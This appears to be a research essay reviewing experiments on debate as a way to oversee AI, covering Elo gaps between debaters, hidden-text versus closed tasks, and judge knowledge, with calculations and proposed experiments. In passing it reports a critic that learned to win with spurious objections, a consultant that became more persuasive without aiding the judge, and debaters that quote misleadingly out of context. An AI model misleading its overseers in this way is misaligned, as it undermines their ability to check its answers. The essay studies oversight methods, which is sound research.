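Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant comes from the judge hearing the case for both answers. Letting the debaters respond to each other adds only two points, and one-round debates, which allow no responses, were as accurate as two-round debates. The judge seems to have gained more from the evidence each side drew from the story than from the rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues suspect the same is true of hidden-passage debates in general, since debate helps less when the judge can read the passage.

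Debate was the only method in which training clearly raised the judge's accuracy. The trained consultant also became more persuasive, winning about half of verdicts, up from 36%, but the judge was no more accurate with it than before. The debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The debater's new skills also carried over to another judge, GPT-4o, which ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the training judge did, while the two judges agreed much less about the versions of the consultant.

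The comparison with double consultancy is less conclusive than it looks because Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultant to persuade a judge who hears only one side, then used the same model in all three forms of consultancy. A consultant trained for double consultancy would have to persuade a judge who also hears the opposing case, and might learn to quote more, as the debater did.

### How far the results reach beyond QuALITY

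Recent training experiments have given debaters harder problems and let the judge see them. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. Its solutions reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments test whether debate produces better solutions, not whether a stronger pair of debaters makes the judge more accurate, so neither directly extends the QuALITY trend.

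Some evidence suggests that the trend doesn't hold for every set of questions about a text. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports debates modelled on the 2024 Google DeepMind study, with debaters and judges of varying capability. Results on BoolQ, the yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, stayed mostly flat as either the debaters or the judge became more capable. Results on QuALITY were more like those of the main debate experiment in the study, as were results on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems with no hidden text. A hidden source may therefore be neither sufficient nor necessary for a visible debater gap.

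Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY after trying other question sets for a few weeks without success. Because they settled on a task where debate worked, it is not representative of possible tasks. Dan Valentine, who ran their experiments with human judges, agreed with a critic on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, that hidden-passage debate is a narrow domain. He noted that the link between debater Elo and judge accuracy "was only tested in QuALITY", and hoped that someone would look for the same trend on other datasets, even ones where debate did not beat the judge's unaided answers.

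## The same debaters compared on extractive and closed tasks

Kenton and colleagues looked for the link between Elo and judge accuracy on question sets other than QuALITY. They had the same five debaters argue before the same judge on extractive and closed tasks. On extractive tasks, debaters with higher Elo made the judge more accurate. On closed tasks, the debaters were closer together in both Elo and judge accuracy. Because the debaters and judge were the same across tasks, this is the most direct evidence of compression. However, the comparison was a small part of a study that made about five million model calls, and the Elo ratings in the comparison come from only 512 pairings.

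### Five debaters and a strong judge

The debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4, so the comparison covers four models. Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the judge, so with best-of-4 it wrote four arguments, picked the one it rated most persuasive, and then judged that argument against an opponent's.

Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the best judge and the strongest debater of the four models. On closed tasks, weak and strong debaters therefore argued before a judge that had the same information and was at least as capable as they were. Debate is meant for cases where the debaters are more capable than the judge, and the gaps between debaters might be larger there.

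### Three comparisons by task type

Kenton and colleagues published the ratings only as graphs and described the differences in words. They don't say how many Elo points separate the debaters on either type of task, or how much the gaps shrink. The table summarises their description of the three rows of graphs.

| What the graphs compare | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Elo when defending correct and incorrect answers | Correct answers are often easier to defend | Correct answers are easier to defend, and the difference is especially visible |
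| Correct-answer advantage and aggregate Elo | Every debater has an advantage, which seems to grow slightly with Elo | Every debater has an advantage, with no clear trend |
| Judge accuracy and aggregate Elo | The judge is more accurate with higher-rated debaters | The debaters differ less in both Elo and judge accuracy |

Stronger models tended to get higher Elo ratings, as in the tournament by Khan and colleagues. In that tournament, better debaters also had a clearly larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer, but in the newer study this trend was slight on extractive tasks and unclear on closed ones.

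The second and third rows support each other, because a larger correct-answer advantage should make the judge more accurate in self-play. The advantage and the judge's accuracy both rose with Elo on extractive tasks, and neither changed much on closed ones. This agreement is some evidence for both results because the advantage was measured in cross-play and the accuracy in self-play.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge depends more on the debaters when it can't see the source. The Elo part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. In their graphs, correct answers had a larger advantage on closed tasks, which shrinks the gap in aggregate Elo even if the debaters' skills are just as far apart.

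Suppose one debater is 150 points better than another on this study's 500-point scale, whichever answer it defends. The table uses invented numbers to show how their aggregate gap changes with the correct side's advantage.

| | Advantage of 100 points | Advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger debater's win rate with the correct answer | 76% | 93% |
| Its win rate with the incorrect answer | 56% | 24% |
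| Its average win rate | 66% | 58% |
| Gap in aggregate Elo | 143 points | 73 points |

The aggregate gap halves although the difference in skill is still 150 points. When the answer decides most debates, few are close enough for the debaters' skill to change the verdict. Separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers avoid this problem because the formula accounts for which side each debater is on. If the gaps between the debaters' correct ratings and between their incorrect ratings were both as wide on closed tasks as on extractive ones, the compression in aggregate Elo would come from the answers alone. Kenton and colleagues plotted the separate ratings but didn't compare these gaps.

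The compressed aggregate gap correctly shows that a better debater changes the verdict less often, but it doesn't reliably show whether that debater has lost its advantage in argument.

Kenton and colleagues also plotted the results for all the question sets together. They write in their summary that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate "across a range of tasks", though they note in the abstract that the improvement was more modest than in earlier studies. The combined trend can't establish that stronger debaters help on closed tasks, because the extractive tasks could account for most or all of it.

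### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge. The results were broadly similar, except that Gemma 7B did better relative to the other debaters. This comparison is the more relevant test of debate as a supervision method, because both debaters based on Gemini Pro 1.5 were more capable than the judge.

The published results for this judge combine all the question sets. Stronger debaters were still associated with higher accuracy overall, but the graphs don't show whether the gaps were smaller on closed tasks. The evidence that they were smaller therefore comes from only one other judge.

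Gemma 7B's improvement is consistent with the tournament by Khan and colleagues, where the gap between a strong and a weak debater was smaller when a weaker judge read the same transcripts. If weaker judges narrow the gap on every task, some of the extractive gap would also disappear under Gemini Pro 1.0, and compression could be smaller with that judge than with Gemini Pro 1.5. Compression could also be larger if the weaker judge had particular trouble following arguments about mathematics or science.

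### How many debates each pair of debaters had

The 512 pairings included an equal number from each question set. Kenton and colleagues don't give the number per set, but it was probably 64. Debates on MMMU require models that can handle images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could. That leaves eight text-only sets, and 512 divides evenly by eight but not by nine.

Kenton and colleagues give the same total and equal division in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and again describe Gemini Pro 1.5 as the only model that can take images. Neither version confirms the figure of 64, so it remains an inference. If Kenton and colleagues did somehow include MMMU, each set contributed about 57 debates, which would make little difference to what follows.

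With 64 debates per set, the three extractive sets supplied 192 debates and the five closed sets 320. Five debaters form ten pairs, so each pair met about 19 times on extractive tasks and 32 times on closed ones. For a win rate $w$ over $n$ debates,

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 11 percentage points for 19 debates between evenly matched debaters. Such debaters would split 19 debates at least as unevenly as 13 to 6 about one time in six.

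The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error, calculated from the inferred numbers of debates. Elo points are on the 500-point scale. The margins assume evenly matched debaters. If the debaters were unequal, the Elo margins would be somewhat wider and the win-rate margins somewhat narrower.

| | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Debates in total | 192 | 320 |
| Debates per pair of debaters | about 19 | 32 |
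| Win rate of one debater against another | ±22 percentage points | ±17 percentage points |
| Elo gap, using only that pair's debates | ±210 points | ±160 points |
| Elo gap, using all the debates | ±120 points | ±95 points |
| Difference between two debaters' correct-answer advantages | ±320 points | ±250 points |

Using all the debates makes the estimated Elo gap between two debaters more precise, because their results against shared opponents also help estimate it. Compression, the difference between a pair's gaps on extractive and closed tasks, still has a wide margin of error of about 155 points. If the stronger debater leads by 200 points on extractive tasks (a 72% win rate), its lead would have to fall to about 45 points on closed tasks (55%) before the change for that pair stood out from chance.

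The overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one pair because it draws on all five debaters. But some of the extra spread that Kenton and colleagues found on extractive tasks is expected by chance, even without any compression, because ratings based on fewer debates scatter more. If all five debaters were equally good, their estimated ratings would typically have a standard deviation of about 44 points on extractive tasks and 34 on closed ones.

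Kenton and colleagues used statistical tests to compare debate with consultancy and direct answering, but they report no test of whether the gaps between debaters differ by task type.

In most of their experiments, Kenton and colleagues ran each question twice, with the order of the answers switched. If each of the 512 pairings stands for two debates, the margins of error could be up to 30% narrower. Even then, the compression for a single pair would need to exceed 100 points to be distinguishable from noise.

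The accuracy results probably rest on more data than the Elo results. The main experiments used 128 questions from each set. If this comparison did too, each debater's accuracy would come from 384 extractive questions and 640 closed ones. At around 80% accuracy, the margins of error would be about four percentage points for extractive tasks and three for closed ones. Comparisons between debaters could be more precise because they argued the same questions. The finding that judge accuracy varies less on closed tasks is therefore easier to trust than the finding that Elo varies less on them.

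The trend in the correct-answer advantage is the least reliable result. Treating each debater as two, one arguing for the correct answer and one for the incorrect answer, leaves only about 10 extractive debates and 16 closed ones per matchup, such as GPT-3.5 with the correct answer against Gemini Pro 1.0 with the incorrect one. Debaters never face themselves in cross-play, so each one's advantage has to be estimated from its debates against others. The margins of error are hundreds of points, so the lack of a clear trend on closed tasks is only weak evidence that stronger debaters benefit no more than weaker ones from having the correct answer.

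### Other differences between the tasks

More debates would make the estimates of the gaps more precise, but they wouldn't show why the gaps differ, because the two groups of question sets also differ in subject, difficulty and how the wrong answers were made.

Reading ability probably affects how well debaters do on QuALITY, where they must find useful evidence in stories of around 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Gemma 7B may have struggled with this. When Kenton and colleagues used it as a judge and added six worked examples to its prompt, it failed to give usable answers on QuALITY, GPQA with explanation and GSM8K, and they suspect the prompts had become too long for it. A gap between Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 on stories could therefore come partly from the length of the text, and might persist even if the judge could read the story too.

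The instructions also differ. On extractive tasks, debaters are told that verified quotations are crucial, that they lose credit for unverified ones, and that they should point out when an opponent hasn't quoted anything. A weak model that copies a sentence inaccurately can therefore lose even if its argument is otherwise good. The prompts for closed tasks don't mention quotations, so debaters can't lose this way.

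Averaging over sets can hide variation within each group. QuALITY and BoolQ each make up a third of the extractive average, but the judge knows almost nothing beforehand on QuALITY and may already know the answer on BoolQ. Kenton and colleagues found many of the same patterns on BoolQ as on QuALITY, but they don't report separate debater ratings for the two. On the closed side, the debaters could be far apart on TruthfulQA and nearly equal on mathematics. With about six debates per pair on each set, separate ratings would have been too imprecise to show whether the gaps differed within a group.

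### The two versions of GPQA

GPQA with and without the expert's explanation is the most closely matched pair in the study because the subject matter is the same. Comparing the two versions would be more informative than comparing whole groups, but Kenton and colleagues don't report that comparison, and it would rely on only 64 debates per version.

This comparison would need little extra work. With just two debaters, about 145 debates on each version would be enough to measure how much the Elo gap between them differs across the versions, to within 100 points on the 500-point scale. Using all five debaters would take about 580 debates on each version for the same precision, because the debates would be spread over ten pairs. Using only two, however, would not show whether other debaters follow the same pattern.

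Even this comparison would change the debaters' task as well as what the judge can see. With the explanation, the debater on the correct side can repeat an expert's reasoning instead of working out its own, which might help a weak model more than a strong one. The debater on the incorrect side has to argue from a text that explains why its answer is wrong. Stronger models may be better at finding a misleading quotation in that text, or they may be more likely to give up.

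A better test would let the debaters read the explanation in every debate but show it to the judge in only half of them, so that only the judge's access changes. The same design would work for QuALITY and BoolQ. Kenton and colleagues had judges answer questions with the article in front of them, but without a debate. All the judges did best this way, which shows how useful the hidden text is, but not how far apart the debaters would be if the judge could read it.

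### Debaters rated against judges instead of each other

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT used more debaters and found that debater ratings barely changed with model capability on either type of task. Their ratings measure something different from what Google DeepMind measured, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the two results.

Engels and colleagues tested 13 models in early 2025, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to a version of ChatGPT-4o. They measured each model's general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, though they acknowledge that this measure is imperfect. The debates had three rounds, and Bob read Alice's latest argument before he replied. The researchers used 20 questions from each of four sets, and the judge couldn't see the source text for the extractive questions.

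| Question set | Type | Judge ratings as models become more capable | Debater ratings as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Closed | Rise | Roughly constant |
| PrOntoQA | Closed | Rise | Roughly constant |
| QuALITY | Extractive | Rise | Roughly constant |
| BoolQ | Extractive | Mostly flat | Mostly flat |

Each model has one rating as a judge and another as a debater. The researchers treat a debate as a contest between the judge and the debaters, and fit the ratings to the results of every combination of judge and debater model. The judge wins by picking the correct answer, which follows from their remark that a judge who guesses at random succeeds half the time. A model's debater rating is higher when judges are wrong more often after hearing it argue.

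These ratings therefore don't measure which of two models is more persuasive, because no debater's rating depends on beating another debater. The two sides in a debate argue for opposite verdicts, but the rating counts a victory for the correct side as a loss for the debater model. Two models get the same rating if judges are equally accurate after hearing them, even if one would win nearly every debate against the other. Engels and colleagues say the flat ratings are expected because debate is adversarial, and ratings would indeed be flat if added skill helped both sides equally.

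Their results therefore have no bearing on whether gaps in aggregate Elo are smaller on closed tasks. To find out, someone would have to run debates between different models from their list and count each model's wins.

A debater's rating is essentially the inverse of judge accuracy, so if stronger debaters made judges more accurate on QuALITY, as in the studies by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, their ratings should have fallen. Engels and colleagues saw no such fall on any of the four sets, so there was no gap in judge accuracy between stronger and weaker debaters, with or without a hidden text. BoolQ differs from the other sets in how much better the stronger judges did, which is not evidence of a debater gap on PrOntoQA or QuALITY.

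The conflict over QuALITY is real but not severe, because 20 questions leave plenty of room for error. Each debater model received about 260 verdicts from 13 judges, but judges who see arguments on the same questions will often make the same mistakes. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error for one debater model is about five percentage points if all the verdicts are independent and about 19 if the judges always agree. The trend across 13 models is more precise than the result for any one of them, but an increase as small as the four points that Arnesen and colleagues obtained by training their debater could easily go unnoticed.

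## Judges who can answer without the debaters

Kenton and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why debaters might be closer in performance on closed tasks. On extractive tasks, the judge relies on the debaters for information it can't get elsewhere, so their skill at finding and presenting evidence matters a lot. On closed tasks, the judge can use the question and its own knowledge instead. Earlier the same year, Khan and colleagues made a stronger claim, that a judge who knows as much as the debaters can use its own expertise and "disregard the debate transcript entirely".

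There is good evidence that judges depend on debaters for information when the text is hidden. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments was more accurate when it read only the debaters' quotations than when it also read their arguments. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations to decide. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes hidden-text debate as forcing the judge to decide solely on the quality of the arguments, which makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill. But the result with quotations alone suggests that much of this sensitivity is to what the debaters reveal, rather than to how well they reason about it.

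It is less clear whether the gaps are smaller on closed tasks because judges can answer them without the debaters. A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be.

### How a judge's knowledge dilutes the gap

The following model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose the judge knows the answers to a share $f$ of the questions and sticks to them whatever the debaters write. The debaters decide the remaining questions, just as they would on an extractive task. Each debater defends the correct answer half the time, so each wins half of the debates on questions the judge knows. If the stronger debater wins a share $w$ of the other debates, its overall win rate is

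$$\text{win rate} = \frac{f}{2} + (1-f)\,w$$

If two debaters are 200 Elo points apart on the usual 400-point scale, the stronger one wins 76% of debates when the judge knows none of the answers. If the judge knows 60% of the answers, the stronger debater wins half of those debates and 76% of the rest, or about 60% overall. That corresponds to a gap of only 73 points, although neither debater's skill has changed.

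The gap in judge accuracy shrinks too. Suppose the judge can answer 60% of the questions alone and always gets them right. On the rest, it is right 60% of the time after self-play debates by the weaker debater and 76% of the time after those by the stronger one. Its accuracy across all questions is then 84% with the weaker debater and 90% with the stronger one, a gap of six percentage points instead of 16.

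A judge's accuracy without a debate gives a rough estimate of $f$, the share of answers the judge already knows. A judge who guesses between two options on the remaining questions will score $f + (1-f)/2$, so a judge who scores 80% knows about 60% of the answers.

| Judge's accuracy in direct answering | Share of answers it knows | Elo gap (200 if the judge knows nothing) | Accuracy gap (16 percentage points if the judge knows nothing) |
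|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 200 | 16 |
| 70% | 40% | 112 | 10 |
| 80% | 60% | 73 | 6 |
| 90% | 80% | 36 | 3 |
| 95% | 90% | 18 | 2 |

Recent judges may be near the bottom of this table even on fairly obscure subjects. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues asked five proprietary models about little-known scientific and technological developments before showing them any debate. The models answered about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly. With judges like these, a 200-point gap would shrink to between 25 and 55 points. All the debaters were copies of the same model, so these experiments can't test whether the gap shrinks this much.

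The judge's knowledge also helps whichever debater has the correct answer. For example, two equally skilled debaters might argue equally well for correct and incorrect answers. If the judge knows 60% of the answers, the debater on the correct side wins all of those debates and half of the others, or 80% overall. The judge's knowledge alone therefore produces a correct-answer advantage of about 241 points.

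### Judges who are sure of wrong answers

A judge can also be certain but wrong. In the next table, the two debaters stay the same and the judge's beliefs vary. The last column shows only the judge's contribution to the advantage, assuming that the truth is no easier to defend on questions where the judge has no opinion.

| What the judge is sure of | Aggregate Elo gap | Accuracy with the weaker debater | Accuracy with the stronger debater | Correct-answer advantage for equal debaters |
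|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 60% | 76% | 0 |
| 60% of answers, all correctly | 73 | 84% | 90% | 241 |
| 50% correctly, 10% wrongly | 73 | 74% | 80% | 147 |
| 30% correctly, 30% wrongly | 73 | 54% | 60% | 0 |

A judge's wrong beliefs narrow the gap between stronger and weaker debaters exactly as much as right ones do, because in either case the debaters can't change the verdict. Wrong beliefs also reduce the advantage of arguing for the correct answer, which depends on how many more answers the judge has right than wrong.

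They also make direct answering a less reliable guide. A judge who is confidently right on 50% of the questions, confidently wrong on 10%, and guesses the rest will score 70%. According to the earlier table, this judge should leave a gap of 112 points, but the real gap is 73. Direct answering therefore tends to underestimate how many questions the debaters cannot influence.

Carro and colleagues tested how firmly judges hold false beliefs. They gave language models acting as judges a mistaken general view of a topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, and then showed them debates on specific claims that followed from it. Claude Sonnet 4 was correct about 13% of the time before the debates and 8% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from about 4% to 20%. Most of the false beliefs therefore survived, which is consistent with the assumption behind the stubborn-judge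 model.

These judges may have been stubborn partly because of their instructions. They were told to respond from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might see these instructions as conflicting. Human judges, who held their own beliefs rather than assigned ones, changed their minds more often. About half of them started with a mistaken view of the topic, and the whole group's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate.

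### What the explanation predicts

If the judge's beliefs are mostly right, judge-dependence predicts that closed tasks will have a smaller gap in aggregate Elo and a larger correct-answer advantage. Kenton and colleagues describe both patterns.

This pattern is some evidence for the judge-dependence explanation, because some alternatives would produce only half of it. A judge that guesses, or always favours the debater in one position, would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker debaters without helping the correct side. But debaters who concede when they have the wrong answer could both narrow the gap and help the correct side, even if the judge knows nothing.

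Separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers could show what kind of knowledge the judge has. If the judge leans towards the correct answer on every question but a good enough argument can still win it over, the separate ratings would still put the debaters 200 points apart, as with any fixed bonus for the correct side. If the judge has instead settled on the correct answer to 60% of the questions and has no view on the rest, the stronger debater wins about 90% of its debates when arguing for the correct answer and about 30% when arguing for the incorrect one. The separate ratings would then put the debaters only about 123 points apart, averaged over the two sides. The ratings that Kenton and colleagues plotted could in principle distinguish these cases, but they rest on too few debates.

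The illustration fits one detail of the published pattern less well. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear tendency for the correct-answer advantage to grow with debater skill on closed tasks. In the illustration, accuracies of 84% and 90% correspond to advantages of about 288 and 390 points, so the stronger debater's advantage is about 100 points larger. However, their margin of error was roughly 250 points, so they could easily have missed a difference of that size.

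### BoolQ, where the text is hidden but the answer may be familiar

BoolQ provides a further test because the judge can't see the article but may already know the answer. If the gap between strong and weak debaters comes from the judge not knowing the answer, it should be smaller on BoolQ than on QuALITY. If it comes from other features of extractive tasks, such as the instructions about quotations, it should be more similar on both.

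The published results don't settle whether this explanation is right. Kenton and colleagues saw similar patterns on BoolQ and QuALITY, but their remark covers the protocols in general, not the gaps between debaters, so it doesn't clearly count against the explanation. The flat judge ratings on BoolQ in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* would be expected if even the less capable judges knew most of the answers, but also if the 20 questions included several that no judge could get right.

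A better test would sort the BoolQ questions by whether the judge answers them correctly without a debate. If the judge knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, it will get 80% right and will know three quarters of those. A 200-point gap between debaters should then shrink to about 45 points on the questions the judge gets right unaided, but stay at 200 on the ones it gets wrong, all of which it guessed.

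Sorting questions by the judge's confidence would be better still, because some of its wrong answers may be firm beliefs rather than guesses. A researcher could ask the judge each question many times and treat the ones where its answer varies as open. The debates would not need to change, so every BoolQ question would keep the same hidden-text format and quotation rules.

### Does the judge really ignore the debate?

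Comparing debate with direct answering shows whether reading a transcript changes how often a judge is right. Kenton and colleagues made this comparison for four judges, always with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, extractive tasks | Debate compared with direct answering, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
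| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The difference between the columns supports the idea that debate helps by supplying missing information. Three of the four judges gained from debates about a hidden text, but only GPT-3.5 clearly gained on closed tasks. That last result is shaky, because even if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, at least one of four independent tests would produce a p-value this low about 14% of the time.

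Gemini Pro 1.5 lost accuracy on closed tasks when it read debates, which counts against the claim that an equally informed judge can disregard the transcript. A judge that ignored the debate on every question it could answer alone would lose accuracy only if the debates did worse than guessing on the remaining questions. Most likely, the debates led Gemini Pro 1.5 away from some correct answers it would otherwise have given. This matters for compression because Kenton and colleagues also used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge when they compared debaters by task type.

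Khan and colleagues' results suggest the same. They had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions where the judge and debaters had the same information. The judge was less accurate with debate than without it on every set except TruthfulQA. Part of the gap may arise because the score without debate came from the best of several ways of prompting a single model. But if the judge had ignored the transcripts, it should have scored about as well as it did without them.

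So the judge's knowledge more plausibly influences its answer than determines it. Debaters would then still have some effect on questions the judge could answer alone, and a better debater would have more. The real gaps on closed tasks may therefore be larger than those in the table of diluted gaps.

How much a judge uses its own knowledge may also depend on the prompt. By default, Kenton and colleagues told their judges to answer without reasoning first. When they let the judges reason in writing, accuracy usually fell or did not change significantly. They suspect that weaker judges followed their own reasoning over better reasoning from the debaters. If so, a judge that reasons at length before answering, as many recent models do, might depend less on the debaters and further narrow the gap between stronger and weaker ones. Nobody has compared this gap with and without such reasoning.

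### Weaker judges and harder questions

Debate doesn't always help more when the judge knows less. It didn't help Gemma 7B on either type of task, and Kenton and colleagues think the model was too weak to learn much from the transcripts. On closed tasks, debate looked most promising for judges that were only moderately less capable than the debaters.

Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models that had been given no false beliefs. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this change was not quite statistically significant, and they think the model may be too close in ability to the debaters. Accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. They consider the idea that debate helps when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate to be tentative, because they didn't vary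 that gap on its own. Debate also helped their human judges, who presumably knew less about the topics than any of the proprietary models.

The debaters also need relevant knowledge. Khan and colleagues thought debate might do better on questions that the judge usually gets wrong, so they tried GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40% on its own. They had the impression that the debaters, also GPT-4, didn't know enough to build a persuasive case. Debaters can influence the verdict when the judge doesn't know the answer, but this won't separate strong debaters from weak ones if none of them can work out the answer.

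A judge can also depend on debaters when it sees the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues gave weaker judges programming problems and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer a rule for transforming grids, along with a stronger model's proposed solutions. On its own, the judge Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied the solutions and the criticism, solved 62.5%. Adding a critic raised the judge's score for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones by 14 points over consultancy.

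Debate helped in three of five pairs of models, and in all three the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the format differs from debates with two assigned sides. But the results suggest that a judge's dependence on a debater comes from what that debater can add for that judge, and that hiding a text from the judge is only one way to create it.

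If that is right, closed tasks don't inherently compress the gap between stronger and weaker debaters. The gap might widen with harder questions and a judge weaker than the debaters, although such a judge may also be worse at recognising the better argument.

### Showing the text to the judge

The most direct test, already suggested for GPQA, is to change only the judge's access to the source text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact. Replacing the judge with a weaker model, however, changes both what the judge knows and how well it follows an argument.

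No published study appears to have run this experiment with the same questions and debaters. Judges saw the story briefly in the 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues and never saw it in those by Michael and colleagues. Comparing the two can't isolate the effect of seeing the story, because the later judges could also question the debaters, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* notes. Debate helps less once the judge can read the passage, but its benefit over a baseline could shrink even if the gap between two debaters stayed the same.

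QuALITY would suit the experiment well because existing results allow a numerical prediction. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy is 48% without the story and 92.5% with it. By the formula for direct answering, it therefore knows almost none of the answers without the story and about 85% with it. When the story was hidden from the judge, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with best-of-16, were about 200 Elo points apart. If judge-dependence is the whole explanation, the gap should fall to about 27 points when the judge can read the story.

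The experiment could go as follows:

1. Run cross-play debates between a strong and a weak debater, with each of them defending both answers to every question.
2. Give every transcript to the judge twice, once with the story and once without it.
3. Give the judge the transcript a third time with an unrelated story of the same length, to check whether a long prompt alone makes it a worse judge.
4. Compare the debaters' win rates under the three conditions, with separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers.

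Reusing the transcripts keeps the arguments identical, so any change in the gap must come from the judge. It is also inexpensive. With 291 questions, as in one match of Khan and colleagues' tournament, having the debaters swap answers would give 582 debates. The margin of error for the Elo gap would be about 28 points when the debaters are nearly even, easily small enough to distinguish a gap of 27 points from one of 200.

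A second version would need new debates in which the debaters know that the judge can read the story. Debaters who know that the judge can't read it may choose quotations that look good only out of context, which a judge with the full text could catch. If they knew that the judge could check, they might argue differently, and a strong debater might adapt better than a weak one. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the gap depends on the judge's access to the text and how much on debaters exploiting the judge's lack of access.

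Researchers could also reveal the story to the judge in stages, such as a quarter, then half, then all of it. If the judge's knowledge explains the smaller gaps on closed tasks, the gap should narrow steadily as the judge's accuracy without a debate rises. If the gap stayed near 200 points even with the full story, something else would have to explain the smaller gaps on closed tasks.

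## Judges who cannot tell a better argument from a worse one

The gap between two debaters can also shrink when the judge needs their help but doesn't reward the better argument. Such a judge may guess, favour whichever debater it reads first, or make mistakes in its own reasoning. Judges who already know the answers also narrow the gap, but they are right more often than judges who guess.

### How guesswork narrows the gap

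Suppose two debaters are 200 Elo points apart when the arguments decide every verdict. If the judge guesses in 60% of debates, the stronger debater wins only half of those, and the gap falls to 73 points. The gap falls by the same amount if the judge already knows the answer in 60% of debates, because the stronger debater again wins only half of them. Always picking the debater in one position has the same effect as guessing, provided each debater takes that position equally often.

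The next table compares knowledge with guesswork for these two invented debaters.

| What decides the verdicts | Aggregate Elo gap | Judge accuracy (weaker, stronger debater) | Correct-answer advantage (weaker, stronger debater) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arguments | 200 | 60%, 76% | 70, 200 |
| Correct knowledge in 60% of debates, the arguments in the rest | 73 | 84%, 90% | 288, 390 |
| Guesswork or position in 60% of debates, the arguments in the rest | 73 | 54%, 60% | 28, 73 |

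A judge's knowledge and guesswork narrow the Elo gap and the accuracy gap equally, but knowledge raises the correct-answer advantage while guesswork shrinks it. Kenton and colleagues found that this advantage was especially visible on closed tasks, so guesswork probably doesn't fully explain the compression, though it could contribute. If the judge knew 40% of the answers and guessed on another 20%, the Elo gap would again be 73 points. With equally skilled debaters, the judge's knowledge alone would give the one arguing for the correct answer a 147-point advantage.

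A judge's accuracy limits how often the judge can be guessing. Guesses between two answers are wrong half the time, so a judge who is right in 85% of debates can be guessing in at most 30% of them. Guessing that often would reduce a 200-point gap only to about 130 points. To cause compression, guessing would also have to be more common on closed tasks than on extractive ones, because guessing at the same rate on both would narrow both gaps equally.

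Researchers could separate these causes by having the judge read each transcript several times, in both orders. If the verdict varies between identical readings, the judge is close to guessing. If it changes with the order, the judge is favoring a position. If the judge picks the same answer whichever debater defends it, the judge probably already believed that answer, or the answer is much easier to defend. The stronger debater gains Elo only from debates it wins whichever answer it defends.

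### Stronger judges spread debaters further apart

In the QuALITY tournament, Khan and colleagues found that the debaters' Elo ratings covered a wider range when the judges were stronger. They attribute this to stronger judges being better at recognising good arguments. Knowledge of the answers can't explain the result, because no judge could see the stories. If the stronger judges had known more of the answers anyway, the range should have been narrower.

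In the match between a version of Claude 2.1 and the plain GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1's lead shrank with each weaker judge. If the weaker judges agreed with GPT-4-Turbo except when they guessed, the Claude 2.1 judge would have to have guessed in about 21% of debates, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge in about 44%, to explain the smaller leads.

Guessing can't explain every difference between judges, because it moves a win rate towards 50% but not past it. In the closer match, where the choice of judge changed the winner, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 won 42.3% of debates with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 52.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. With 582 debates, 52.7% could be a chance deviation from 50%. But guessing in 44% of debates would have raised the win rate only to about 46%, so the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge may have favoured text from its own model. That would also have narrowed the gap in the other match.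 The Claude 2.1 judge is better evidence for guessing, because its gap was smaller than GPT-4-Turbo's, whereas favouring its own model would have widened the gap.

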